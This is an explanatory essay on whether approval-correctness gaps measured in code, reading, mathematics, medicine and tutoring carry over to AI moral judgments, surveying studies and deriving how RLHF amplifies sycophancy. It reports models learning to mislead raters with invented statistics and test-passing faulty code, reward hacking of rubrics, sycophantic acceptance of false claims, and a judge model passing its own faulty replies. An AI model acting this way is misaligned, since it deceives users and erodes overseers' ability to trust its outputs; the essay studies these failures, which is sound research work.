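# Extrapolating approval-correctness gaps from checkable questions to moral judgment

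## What an approval-correctness gap is and why it might carry over to morality

Developers train chatbots and other AI models partly on human approval. People judge the models' answers, and training makes the models more likely to give the kinds of answers people judged well. Approval here means any positive judgment of an answer, such as a high score, a thumbs-up or a choice of one answer over another. People can approve of wrong answers, and the approval-correctness gap is the extent to which approval differs from correctness. Researchers have measured this gap in checkable domains, which are subjects such as arithmetic and programming where people can test an answer against something other than another opinion. Models also give moral verdicts, telling people that an act, a person or a policy is right, wrong, permitted or at fault. Nobody has an answer key for these verdicts, and philosophers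 dispute what it means for one to be correct, so it is an open question what, if anything, the measurements from checkable domains imply about them.

Suppose three siblings share the cost of their mother's funeral. One of them asks a model to add up bills of 2,480, 1,175 and 960 euros, and the model answers 4,515. A rater (a person whose judgments developers use to train or evaluate a model) approves the answer after a glance at the figures, but the correct total is 4,615. The same sibling then asks whether her brother, who earns four times what she does, wronged the others by paying only a third. The model answers that he did, and the rater approves that answer too.

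Anyone with a calculator can show that the sum is wrong and that the rater made a mistake. Checking a few hundred sums shows how often raters make such mistakes. With the brother, one can point out that another rater disagrees, that this rater would change her mind on hearing that he had paid for the nursing home, or that she might have approved the opposite verdict in a similar case last week. These are all reasons for doubt, but each sets one moral judgment against another without showing which is wrong. Formal tests of models have much the same limit. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mainly examine whether models can match human judgments.

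### How approval trains a model

Preference training means training a model to give answers that raters prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes in three steps. First, people evaluate a set of answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those evaluations, because paying people to judge every answer in a long training run would cost too much. Finally, they train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

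Where raters choose between two answers, developers commonly fit the reward model with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives answer A a score *a* and answer B a score *b*, and the scores predict the choice:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Developers adjust the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

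The formula has no term for correctness. Correctness raises an answer's score only to the extent that it sways raters, and anything else that sways them raises the score in the same way. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive, long or sycophantic (a sycophantic answer endorses the user's view or conduct because it is the user's, beyond what the evidence supports). Training may also produce answers that score well with the reward model but that any human reader would find bad, such as barely readable summaries. Developers can spot and discard those, but wrong answers that convince people are much harder to catch because they can convince the developers too.

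### Counting false approval

False approval is approval of an answer that is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Take an invented example in which raters judge 100 answers from a model, half of them right:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Raters approve 20 of the 50 wrong answers, so the false approval rate is 40%. Suppose preference training makes the model more fluent and confident but no better at the task, so it still gets 50 answers right. Raters now approve 42 of the right answers and 33 of the wrong ones. Overall approval has risen from 60% to 75%, while correctness has stayed at 50% and the false approval rate has risen to 66%. Wen and colleagues found this pattern with real raters in question answering and programming, where approval rose by 6 to 14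 percentage points and correctness barely changed.

For moral verdicts, we can fill in only the bottom row of the table. We can count how many verdicts raters approve and how many they reject, but nobody can sort the verdicts into right and wrong by a method that both sides of a moral dispute would accept. These totals don't determine the false approval rate. Sixty approvals and forty rejections are compatible with a rate of zero, if the raters rejected every wrong verdict, and with a rate of 100%, if they rejected only right ones. People can rate models' moral advice as highly as that of professional ethicists, or higher, according to work by Dillion and colleagues cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026). Those ratings measure approval, so they leave the false approval rate unknown.

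### The inference, step by step

The case for expecting a gap in morality runs as follows.

1. In checkable domains, approval departs from correctness, and training on approval can make the departure larger.
2. Developers train models' moral verdicts by the same kind of approval.
3. Whatever makes approval depart from correctness in checkable domains is also at work when raters judge moral verdicts. (This is the step that needs defence.)
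4. So models' moral verdicts probably contain approval-driven error too.

Approval is one of several sources of a model's moral views. *Against Coercion* (2026) distinguishes between the moral regularities a model absorbs from human writing and those that developers instil through RLHF or a written constitution. Some systems have learned directly from moral judgments, such as Delphi, which was presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced ethical judgments to predict what people think of everyday situations. There is some evidence that preference training also affects how general chatbots reason about morality. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored 13 models on six dilemmas, using Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. A coding version of Qwen3, which had received much less preference training on moral matters, used a more limited moral vocabulary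 and scored lower than its general-purpose counterpart, although their underlying abilities were comparable. The comparison is suggestive at best, because tuning a model for code changes other things as well, and the top of Kohlberg's scale closely resembles what RLHF rewards.

In one respect, approval matters more in ethics than in the subjects where researchers have measured it. A developer who wants better code can run the code and reward what passes. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) point out in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that ethics has no such rule-based verifier, so they tried rewarding good moral argument instead. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had a small Google model write eight arguments on each from an assigned ethical standpoint. The model then compared its own arguments in pairs, and they rewarded the ones it preferred. Its preferences were fairly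 close to those of people. On a separate set of pairs with human ratings, it agreed with the raters in 78.5% of the cases where it had a stable preference.

Training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. But its tendency to side with whoever told the story, whichever party that was, hardly changed (45.3% before, 44.0% after), and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The experiment used one small model with a machine as the rater, and a fable's accepted moral is a reference answer rather than moral truth. Still, it shows that training on preferences over moral arguments can change how a model delivers verdicts without improving them on the available tests.

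The third premise has some support, because the same people often rate answers to both kinds of question, at the same speed, and a confident tone may well impress them whatever the topic. But some of the ways models win false approval are specific to one subject. The programmers Wen and colleagues recruited, for example, judged code largely by writing a few simple tests, which the trained model's faulty programs tended to pass. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for moral questions.

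Optimists about AI and philosophy also need results on checkable questions to carry over to morality. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to build several very capable AIs that reason by different rules, find out which rules do best on questions with verifiable answers, and then trust those rules on questions without them. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the plan could fail, because good reasoning about verifiable matters may differ from good reasoning about morality, where getting the right answer may depend on starting from the right intuitions. If that worry is sound, it also weakens the case for expecting errors to carry over. People who expect success on checkable questions to carry over to ethics can't dismiss out of hand the idea that errors do too. Relying on that idea, in turn, requires an answer to Shulman's proposal that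 good reasoning would also carry over.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The argument has a precedent in moral philosophy. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the claim that natural selection has heavily influenced what human beings value. People across cultures tend to judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Street argues against the stance-independent view that moral correctness does not depend on anyone's attitudes, actual or idealised. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how natural selection relates to the moral truth, and she argues that neither of the two possible answers works.

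Suppose natural selection's influence on human values has no relation to moral truth. Then selection has pushed those values around the way wind and tide push a boat whose owner wants to reach Bermuda, and only astonishing luck would have landed them on the truth. In Street's view, careful reflection cannot fix this, because people can assess a moral judgment only by relying on other moral judgments, which selection has shaped too.

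Street treats the alternative, that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. An animal clearly benefits from noticing a fire or a predator. It is much less clear what our ancestors gained from perceiving a moral truth, beyond what they gained from the behaviour it led to. Parents who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the judgment was true. This simpler explanation also accounts for tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group, which it would be odd to explain as the result of grasping a moral truth.

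An argument of this type challenges the justification for a belief but leaves open whether the belief is true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that they were given a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad also stress how controversial these arguments are. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, maintains that the main objections to the tracking hypothesis fail. *Dehorning the Darwinian dilemma for normative realism* offers a rival evolutionary explanation in which moral judgment is a by-product of evolution. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one horn of the Darwinian dilemma if a particular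 normative claim is true, and the other horn if it is false. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already face.

A parallel argument can be made with approval in place of reproductive fitness. Preference training shapes a model's moral verdicts by rewarding what raters approve of. If their approval does not follow moral correctness, the resulting verdicts are correct only by luck. Dale and Saad come close to this argument when they suggest that a capable AI might question its own values on learning that those values were partly selected by humans, who often influence one another's values in ways unrelated to truth.

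The recast argument has a large advantage over Street's because we can measure how well approval tracks correctness in other subjects. Nobody can measure how often natural selection produces true moral beliefs, so Street has to weigh rival explanations against each other. Measuring approval lets us treat tracking as a matter of degree. In the invented example above, raters approved 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones before training, and 84% and 66% afterwards. Approval is still evidence of correctness after training, but much weaker evidence. Raters also usually try to pick out the correct answer, whereas natural selection has no aim, so there is more reason to expect approval to track the truth than fitness.

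Street's demand for an explanation still applies after the change, though. We can easily explain why approval should follow correctness in arithmetic, since a rater can redo the sum and teachers have marked her sums since childhood. Anyone who trusts approval in morality needs to give a similar explanation.

### Three questions about the moral gap

Three questions about a gap in moral verdicts are easy to confuse:

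- How large is it? That is, what share of wrong moral verdicts do raters approve?
- How well could anyone detect it?
- What would it consist in?

Without an answer key, a gap is hard to detect, but it is not necessarily large. Raters might be excellent judges of moral questions and have no way to prove it. What counts as a gap depends on what makes a moral verdict correct. On a stance-independent view, where moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks, false approval is approval of a verdict that gets those facts wrong. Other philosophers tie correctness to idealised approval, which is the approval people would give if they were informed, impartial and reflective. On their view, the gap is the difference between idealised approval and what a hurried rater actually approves. The choice between these views can also affect how large the gap is.

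Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, suggests that ethics may need special care in AI training because it may be unusually difficult to evaluate and because it may be specific to human beings rather than objectively correct. These two reasons lead to different expectations about error. Some people expect more error in moral verdicts than in checkable answers, arguing that raters bring strong convictions to moral questions and that nothing outside morality exposes their mistakes. Others expect less, arguing that approval, at least of the right kind, may be part of what makes a moral verdict correct.

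## Measuring the gap where answers can be checked

Both expectations start from measurements in checkable domains, so they depend a good deal on how researchers made those measurements. To show that training on approval produces false approval, a study needs an answer key independent of the raters, raters who don't see that key, and a comparison of the same model before and after preference training.

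The answer key exposes mistakes that all the raters share. It is hidden from raters because they would otherwise approve whatever matched it, and their false approval rate would be near zero however misleading the answers were. It also helps to hide which version of the model wrote an answer, since raters who expect the trained version to be better may judge it more kindly. Comparing false approval rates before and after training separates the effect of training from mistakes that raters would make anyway. If raters approve 40% of a model's wrong answers both before and after, they are poor judges, but training hasn't made the model any more misleading.

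### Human raters on reading and code

Wen and colleagues met all three conditions. In their reading task, each question was about a passage a few thousand words long and had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A small model (Llama-2-7B) chose an option and argued for it. The raters were 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, another small model (DeepSeek-Coder-7B) wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct judgments.

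A program counted as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. The answer key for the reading task came from three to five other readers who had no time limit. Reading is therefore less purely checkable than code, because its key consists of human judgments much like the raters' own, although they were made more slowly and pooled.

Wen and colleagues did three training runs, two for reading and one for code. One reading run used a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. The other used a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one. For code, they had too few human judgments to build a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest official tests. They chose this stand-in because raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests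 per program on average. It correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

| Training run | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
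| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly moved in any of the runs. Raters already approved between 30% and 47% of wrong answers before training, and training added another 18 to 24 points. In one of the reading runs they ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, when tossing a coin between the two options would have been wrong half the time. (The tally treats "unsure" as a rejection, so the comparison with a coin is only rough.)

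Several more mundane explanations for the rise in false approval don't fit the data. Wen and colleagues calculated false approval only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained version failing on trickier questions. The raters also didn't put less effort into checking the trained version. On the reading task they used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for most raters (71% and 76% in the reading runs and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people didn't drive the result. With only ten programmers, though, the rise in their error rates was barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.049).

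One rater accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because it seemed to be supported by statistics, which the trained model had made up. The untrained model also invented evidence, but that evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other within the same answer. In one programming case, the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's program was also harder to read, which made raters more likely to rely on tests.

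To test whether training on any reward would have had the same effect, Wen and colleagues trained the models again on an accurate reward, which gave credit only for the right option or for a program that passed all the official tests. People then judged 160 of the original 250 questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose slightly or even fell, and false approval grew much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. This is good evidence that flaws in the approval-based rewards caused most of the problem. The evidence is clearer for code than for reading, because the accurate reward did not reward the reading model for improving its arguments. They stayed unconvincing, and raters often answered "unsure", so bad writing may explain some of the improvement in false approval on that task.

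The models date from 2023 and were small even then. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the raters' skill or give them more time, and a rater with an hour for each program would presumably catch more faults. Later studies mostly extend this work by replacing the human raters with a model. This makes experiments easier to repeat under different conditions, but they no longer measure human approval directly.

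### When a model stands in for the rater

When a reward model stands in for raters during training, the raters' approval can differ from correctness, and the reward model's scores can differ from the raters' approval. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the second gap in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

They needed far more judgments than people could supply, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, and then optimised a language model's answers to score well with one of these stand-ins. The stand-in's score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, then peaked and fell. One simple way to optimise is to have the model write many answers and keep the one that the stand-in scores highest. For this method, a short formula fitted the gold score well:

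gold reward = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour. *α* sets how quickly the reward rises at the start, and *β* sets how quickly the gains disappear. If, for illustration, *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to zero when *d* is 10, while the stand-in's score keeps rising. The gold reward climbed higher with stand-ins that were larger or trained on more comparisons.

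Because the gold standard was a model, the experiment provides no evidence about correctness. It shows that if you optimise hard enough for an imitation of a judge, the judge's own score eventually drops. This failure is different from false approval and easier to notice.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of failure in a newer form of training. To train models on open-ended questions, developers now often write a rubric for each question, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A second model, the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier or a strong one. They compared the verifiers' judgments with those of a panel of three leading models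 from different companies. The weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92% of both.

Under the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit at each stage. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate test with physician-written rubrics. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, much like the rise and fall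 that Gao and colleagues described.

The strong verifier applied the rubrics well, but the answers still got worse. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers for 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when judging without them. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the content of the rubrics, though they present only correlations. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to criteria that penalise errors and other faults. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false.

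The panel is an imperfect answer key. Mahmoud and colleagues found that its decisions on individual criteria agreed with those of human experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another, but the panel and the verifiers could still share blind spots. They also ran each training condition only once. Even so, the medical result is a warning for anyone who hopes to make approval more reliable by telling raters exactly what to look for, because the answers became less accurate even though the strong verifier mostly followed the rubric when giving credit.

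Both teams also tried to detect the problem without consulting a key. Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe to detect faulty code almost perfectly in a model they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Wen's probe did little better than guessing on models whose training had unintentionally taught them to mislead people. Mahmoud and colleagues had more success measuring how closely a model's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can see the rubric. In every run, the resemblance was closest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores. But the method needs a rubric, and the team could confirm that it worked only by comparing it with the panel's scores.

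### Agreement with the user

Raters may also approve an answer because it matches what the user already thinks. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this in about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed, for example in truthfulness, tone or agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how well each feature predicted which answer people chose, holding the others constant. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, though raters also tended to favour more truthful answers.

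This analysis has no independent answer key, and a model did the labelling, so it can't provide a false approval rate. It does identify a feature that raters reward whether or not the answer is correct. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues asked people to choose between a correct answer and a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception. People usually chose the correct one, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. As Wen and colleagues note, the persuasive answers came from a model explicitly told to deceive, so the experiment is better evidence of what people can fall for than of what ordinary training produces.

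### Proofs of false theorems

A model that learns from such choices may come to accept claims it could have refuted. Mathematics is a good place to test for this because whether a theorem is false doesn't depend on what anyone wants to hear. Early tests used school arithmetic problems with a piece of information removed or a contradictory one added. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, object that these problems are muddled rather than false, and that models had probably seen many of the originals in training.

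Petrov and colleagues built 504 false statements from 2025 mathematics competition problems. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with given corners. The altered version tells the model being tested to show that the difference is 40, which is false. A model with access to the official solutions drafted the alterations, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined them to look plausible and discarded those that were too easy to spot. Another model then judged whether each answer "proved" the false statement or caught the error, and its labels agreed with human labels in 95% of the cases the researchers checked.

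GPT-5, the best of the ten models, offered a proof of the false statement 29.0% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst, did so 70.2% of the time. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to do this less often (correlation −0.62), although DeepSeek-V3.1 was the third-best solver. Most models were also more likely to accept a false statement if they had failed to solve the original problem. GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of false statements when it had failed to solve the original and 21.5% when it had solved it. The difference was small for GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.

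Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, but some of their results suggest that deference to the user is only part of it. In one experiment, they altered the conversation so that a model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself, then asked it for a proof. This raised the acceptance rate by as much as 15.6 points. If models accepted false theorems only to please users, they should be no more willing to accept their own. They seem to have a broader habit of trying to prove whatever they are asked to prove. This is partly because they don't check the statement even when they are able to, since telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the problem first cut its acceptance rate by 34.1 points.

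Most of these figures measure how often a model accepts a false claim, and nobody approves or rejects the resulting proof. An experiment by Petrov and colleagues comes closer to measuring false approval. They had two models each write four answers to each problem, then pick the best of their own four by comparing them in pairs. This lowered the rate of false proofs by only 5 to 9 points, well short of what was possible, because the models often preferred a proof of the false statement to an answer that pointed out the error.

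Human experts are harder to fool, at least when they have time. *QEDBench* (2026) includes experts' marks for models' attempts at university-level problems, and two of the problems contain false claims. One is to prove a statement about minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the smallest total weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 based its proof on invented facts, and the expert gave it zero. GPT-5 Pro noticed that the statement was false, but then offered a proof of something else that was also false. On the other problem, in algebra, another OpenAI model did all the work needed to refute the statement but missed this and declared it true. A hurried rater might miss errors like these, but the experts caught them.

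Newer models have improved at mathematics faster than at recognising false claims. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same research group as *BrokenMath*, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It also tests models on 87 false statements based on recent research papers, and finds that they still frequently claim to prove such statements. However, a newsletter by Doroshenko relays scores of 73.7% for GPT-5.5 and 36.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on what appears to be the March edition of this test. If those figures are right, one version of a model can accept far fewer false claims than the last, so any single rate soon goes out of date.

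### Tutoring under pressure

Students often hold false beliefs and want to hear that they are right. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would stand by a correction when such a student pushed back. They collected 360 common misconceptions from six subjects and used 252 for the main test. In each conversation, a simulated student states the misconception and the model replies. The student then pushes back by citing class notes, asking not to be made to feel stupid, or bringing up some advanced theory in which the claim might hold. Kasneci and Kasneci scored only the model's second reply.

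The models gave way in 14.1% of 4,529 conversations. The rate was highest in chemistry (17.5%) and economics (16.9%) and lowest in biology (10.4%). Based on the published counts, it was about 13% in physics and computer science and 14% in mathematics. GPT-5.2 gave way most often to emotional appeals (18.1%) and class notes (16.8%), while Claude gave way most often to advanced theory (17.9%). The student's confidence made little difference to GPT-5.2. Claude's rate was highest, at 27.0%, when a hesitant student brought up advanced theory.

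The true rate may well be higher. Two models, again GPT-5.2 and Claude, acted as judges. Kasneci and Kasneci read the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and decided that the tutor had given way in 520. They also read a random sample of 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that the tutor had given way in 10. If that sample is typical, the overall rate is closer to 23% than to 14%, although a sample this small allows only a rough estimate.

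The judges' mistakes also measure false approval, with models as raters. GPT-5.2 flagged 120 replies in the whole experiment, while Claude flagged 634. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, including the 322 that the final labels counted as giving way. It was also lenient towards Claude's replies, so favouritism explains at most part of the result. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that a warm, hedged reply that abandons the correction looks very much like good teaching. A strong model approved the wrong replies even though the misconception and its correction had both been written down in advance.

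### What the measurements have in common

The table below compares the main results. The last column gives the approximate date of the models whose answers each team tested.

| Domain | Checker | Quantity measured | Result | Date of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (Wen and colleagues) | Readers without a time limit | Share of wrong answers that people approve, before and after training | 41% → 65% and 47% → 70% | 2023 |
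| Programming (Wen and colleagues) | Official tests | Same | 30% → 48% | 2023 |
| General instructions (Gao and colleagues) | A large reward model | "Gold" score as the stand-in's score rises | Rises, then falls | 2022 or earlier |
| Chatbot answers (Sharma and colleagues) | None | How well matching the user's beliefs predicts people's choices | Among the strongest predictors | 2022 |
| Medicine (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Panel of three models | Share of new credits that the panel rejects | Weak verifier 39% → 65%, strong 15–21% | 2024 |
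| Science (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Panel of three models | Same | Weak verifier 63% → 75%, strong 19–28% | 2024 |
| Medicine, strong verifier (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Same panel, without rubrics | Change on a seven-point scale | Factual correctness −0.85, overall quality −1.02 | 2024 |
| Competition mathematics (Petrov and colleagues) | Official solutions, applied by a model | Share of false theorems that a model "proves" | 29% to 70% | 2025 |
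| School subjects (Kasneci and Kasneci) | Standard corrections, applied by models and people | Share of replies that give way on a misconception | 14% overall, 10% to 17.5% by subject | 2025 |

Only a few of these rows are comparable with one another. Reading and programming use the same measure and human raters, though the raters' time, the models and the rewards differ. The two sets of verifier results for medicine and science differ only in subject matter. The school subjects can be compared within their row, as can the models that tried to prove false theorems within theirs. The 14% for tutoring and the 29% for GPT-5 in mathematics are not comparable, because the first is the rate at which models abandon a correction under pressure and the second is the rate at which they accept a false premise from the start. Only the reading and programming rows report a rate of human approval.

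It is natural to expect the gap to grow as answers become harder to check, with moral verdicts among the hardest. Comparing one study in the table with another can't confirm this. Comparisons within a study are fairer, and most point in the expected direction. Raters approved more wrong answers in reading, where they had only the passage and a few minutes, than in programming, where they could run the code. Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the verifier, and the weak one gave far more undeserved credit. Petrov and colleagues compared proof problems with final-answer problems that each model found about equally hard, and most models accepted more false statements when they had to write a proof. Three models accepted fewer, including DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate was 18.3 points lower.

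Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A verifier that often disagrees with the panel will, almost by definition, give credit that the panel rejects. The change during training is more informative. The share of undeserved credit grew under the weak verifier and stayed level under the strong one, which suggests that training teaches the model to exploit weaknesses in checking when there are enough of them. In mathematics, the comparison between solved and unsolved problems sorts them by how hard they were for the model to solve, but a proof that is hard to find may still be easy to check.

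The rate of giving way shows no clear order across school subjects. Mathematics and physics rank next to each other in the middle, and chemistry has a higher rate than economics, even though one might expect economics answers to be harder to check. Every misconception in the test came with a standard correction, so the subjects may not have differed much in how easily a judge could check them. The kind of pressure and the choice of model mattered more. Claude gave way in 30.2% of the chemistry conversations that brought in advanced theory, but in only 3.2% of the physics conversations with an emotional appeal.

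The measurements give reason to expect that undeserved approval of moral verdicts also tends to increase when checking gets worse and everything else stays the same. They don't show by how much, because no two teams measured the difficulty of checking on the same scale, and each team had some reference to check against. A curve drawn from code through medicine to ethics would have no common unit for either the difficulty of checking or the amount of undeserved approval.

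## Working out what sets the size of the gap

Without a common scale, nobody can predict the rate of false approval for moral verdicts from the rate for code alone. It is better to find out what causes false approval in checkable domains, then estimate how much of each cause is present in moral questions.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for part of this: how much preference training changes the rate at which a model endorses a user's false beliefs. The false approval rate also depends on how people judge the answers, but a model that endorses more false beliefs gives people more wrong answers of a kind they tend to like.

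### How training reweights answers

In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think the answer is yes. (It is no.) The model could respond in many ways. Call each possible answer *y*, and let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the model gives it before preference training. The reward model gives the answer a score, *r*(*y*). Training looks for new probabilities π(*y*) that raise the average score without moving too far from the original behaviour. In mathematical terms, it maximises

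average of *r* − KL(π, π₀) / *β*

KL is the KL divergence, the same measure of distance from the original model that Gao and colleagues used. *β* is the training pressure. The larger it is, the less the distance counts against a change and the harder training pursues reward. (It is unrelated to the *β* in Gao and colleagues' formula.) The best solution is

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*βr*(*y*)) / *Z*

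where *Z* is the average of exp(*βr*) over the original model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. In other words, training multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight, exp(*βr*), that grows with its reward.

Now let *g*(*y*) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *g* is then the model's chance of agreeing. Before training it is the average of *g* under the old probabilities. After training it is the old average of *g* × exp(*βr*), divided by *Z*. Subtract the first from the second, remember that *Z* is itself the old average of exp(*βr*), and the result is

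change in agreement = (average of *g* × exp(*βr*) − average of *g* × average of exp(*βr*)) / *Z* = Cov(*g*, exp(*βr*)) / *Z*

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. *Z* is always positive, so agreement with the false belief rises exactly when the covariance between agreeing and the weight is positive.

The derivation works for any feature of an answer. If *g* marks answers that contain invented statistics, like the ones that fooled Wen and colleagues' readers, the formula instead gives the growth in the frequency of such answers. It therefore also applies to persuasion error, which is approval that a wrong answer gets because it was made convincing.

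When every answer either agrees or corrects, the formula becomes simpler. Let *p* be the model's chance of agreeing before preference training. Let *M*₁ be the average weight of the agreeing answers and *M*₀ the average weight of the correcting ones. Then

change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*)(*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *Z*

Under weak pressure, exp(*βr*) is close to 1 + *βr* and *Z* is close to 1, so the change is roughly *β* × *p*(1 − *p*) × Δ, where Δ is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting.

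More training can reverse the direction of the change as well as increase its size, so average scores can be a poor guide to the effect of strong training. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the rest of the time. Correcting answers average 0.5, so weak training makes the model agree more. Once *β* passes about 0.3, the few excellent corrections are weighted so heavily that training makes the model agree less than it did before.

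### From rater bias to reward

Training can amplify a reward's bias towards agreement but can't create one. A reward based on program tests favours wrong answers only if the tests are badly written. When the reward is based on people's choices, the bias comes from those choices, and Shapira and colleagues work out which ones matter.

Rater bias is measured only on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If a rater chooses the agreeing answer with probability *q*, the log-odds of that choice are ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)). A 50% chance gives 0, a 60% chance gives 0.41 and a 73% chance gives 1. The rater bias is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly, the reward difference Δ equals the rater bias.

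The bias can be negative even when raters choose agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose four-fifths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, and the remaining fifth win only 2% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 56% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are −0.1, because the few answers they strongly reject outweigh the many they mildly prefer. Weak training therefore makes the model agree less. When raters' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a positive bias guarantees a positive reward difference only if it is large enough to outweigh the misfit.

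The bias favors whichever side of an issue the user is on. Raters might prefer answers that agree with the landlord when a landlord asks and with the tenant when a tenant asks. Even if a developer collected equal numbers of questions from landlords and tenants, the reward model would still learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

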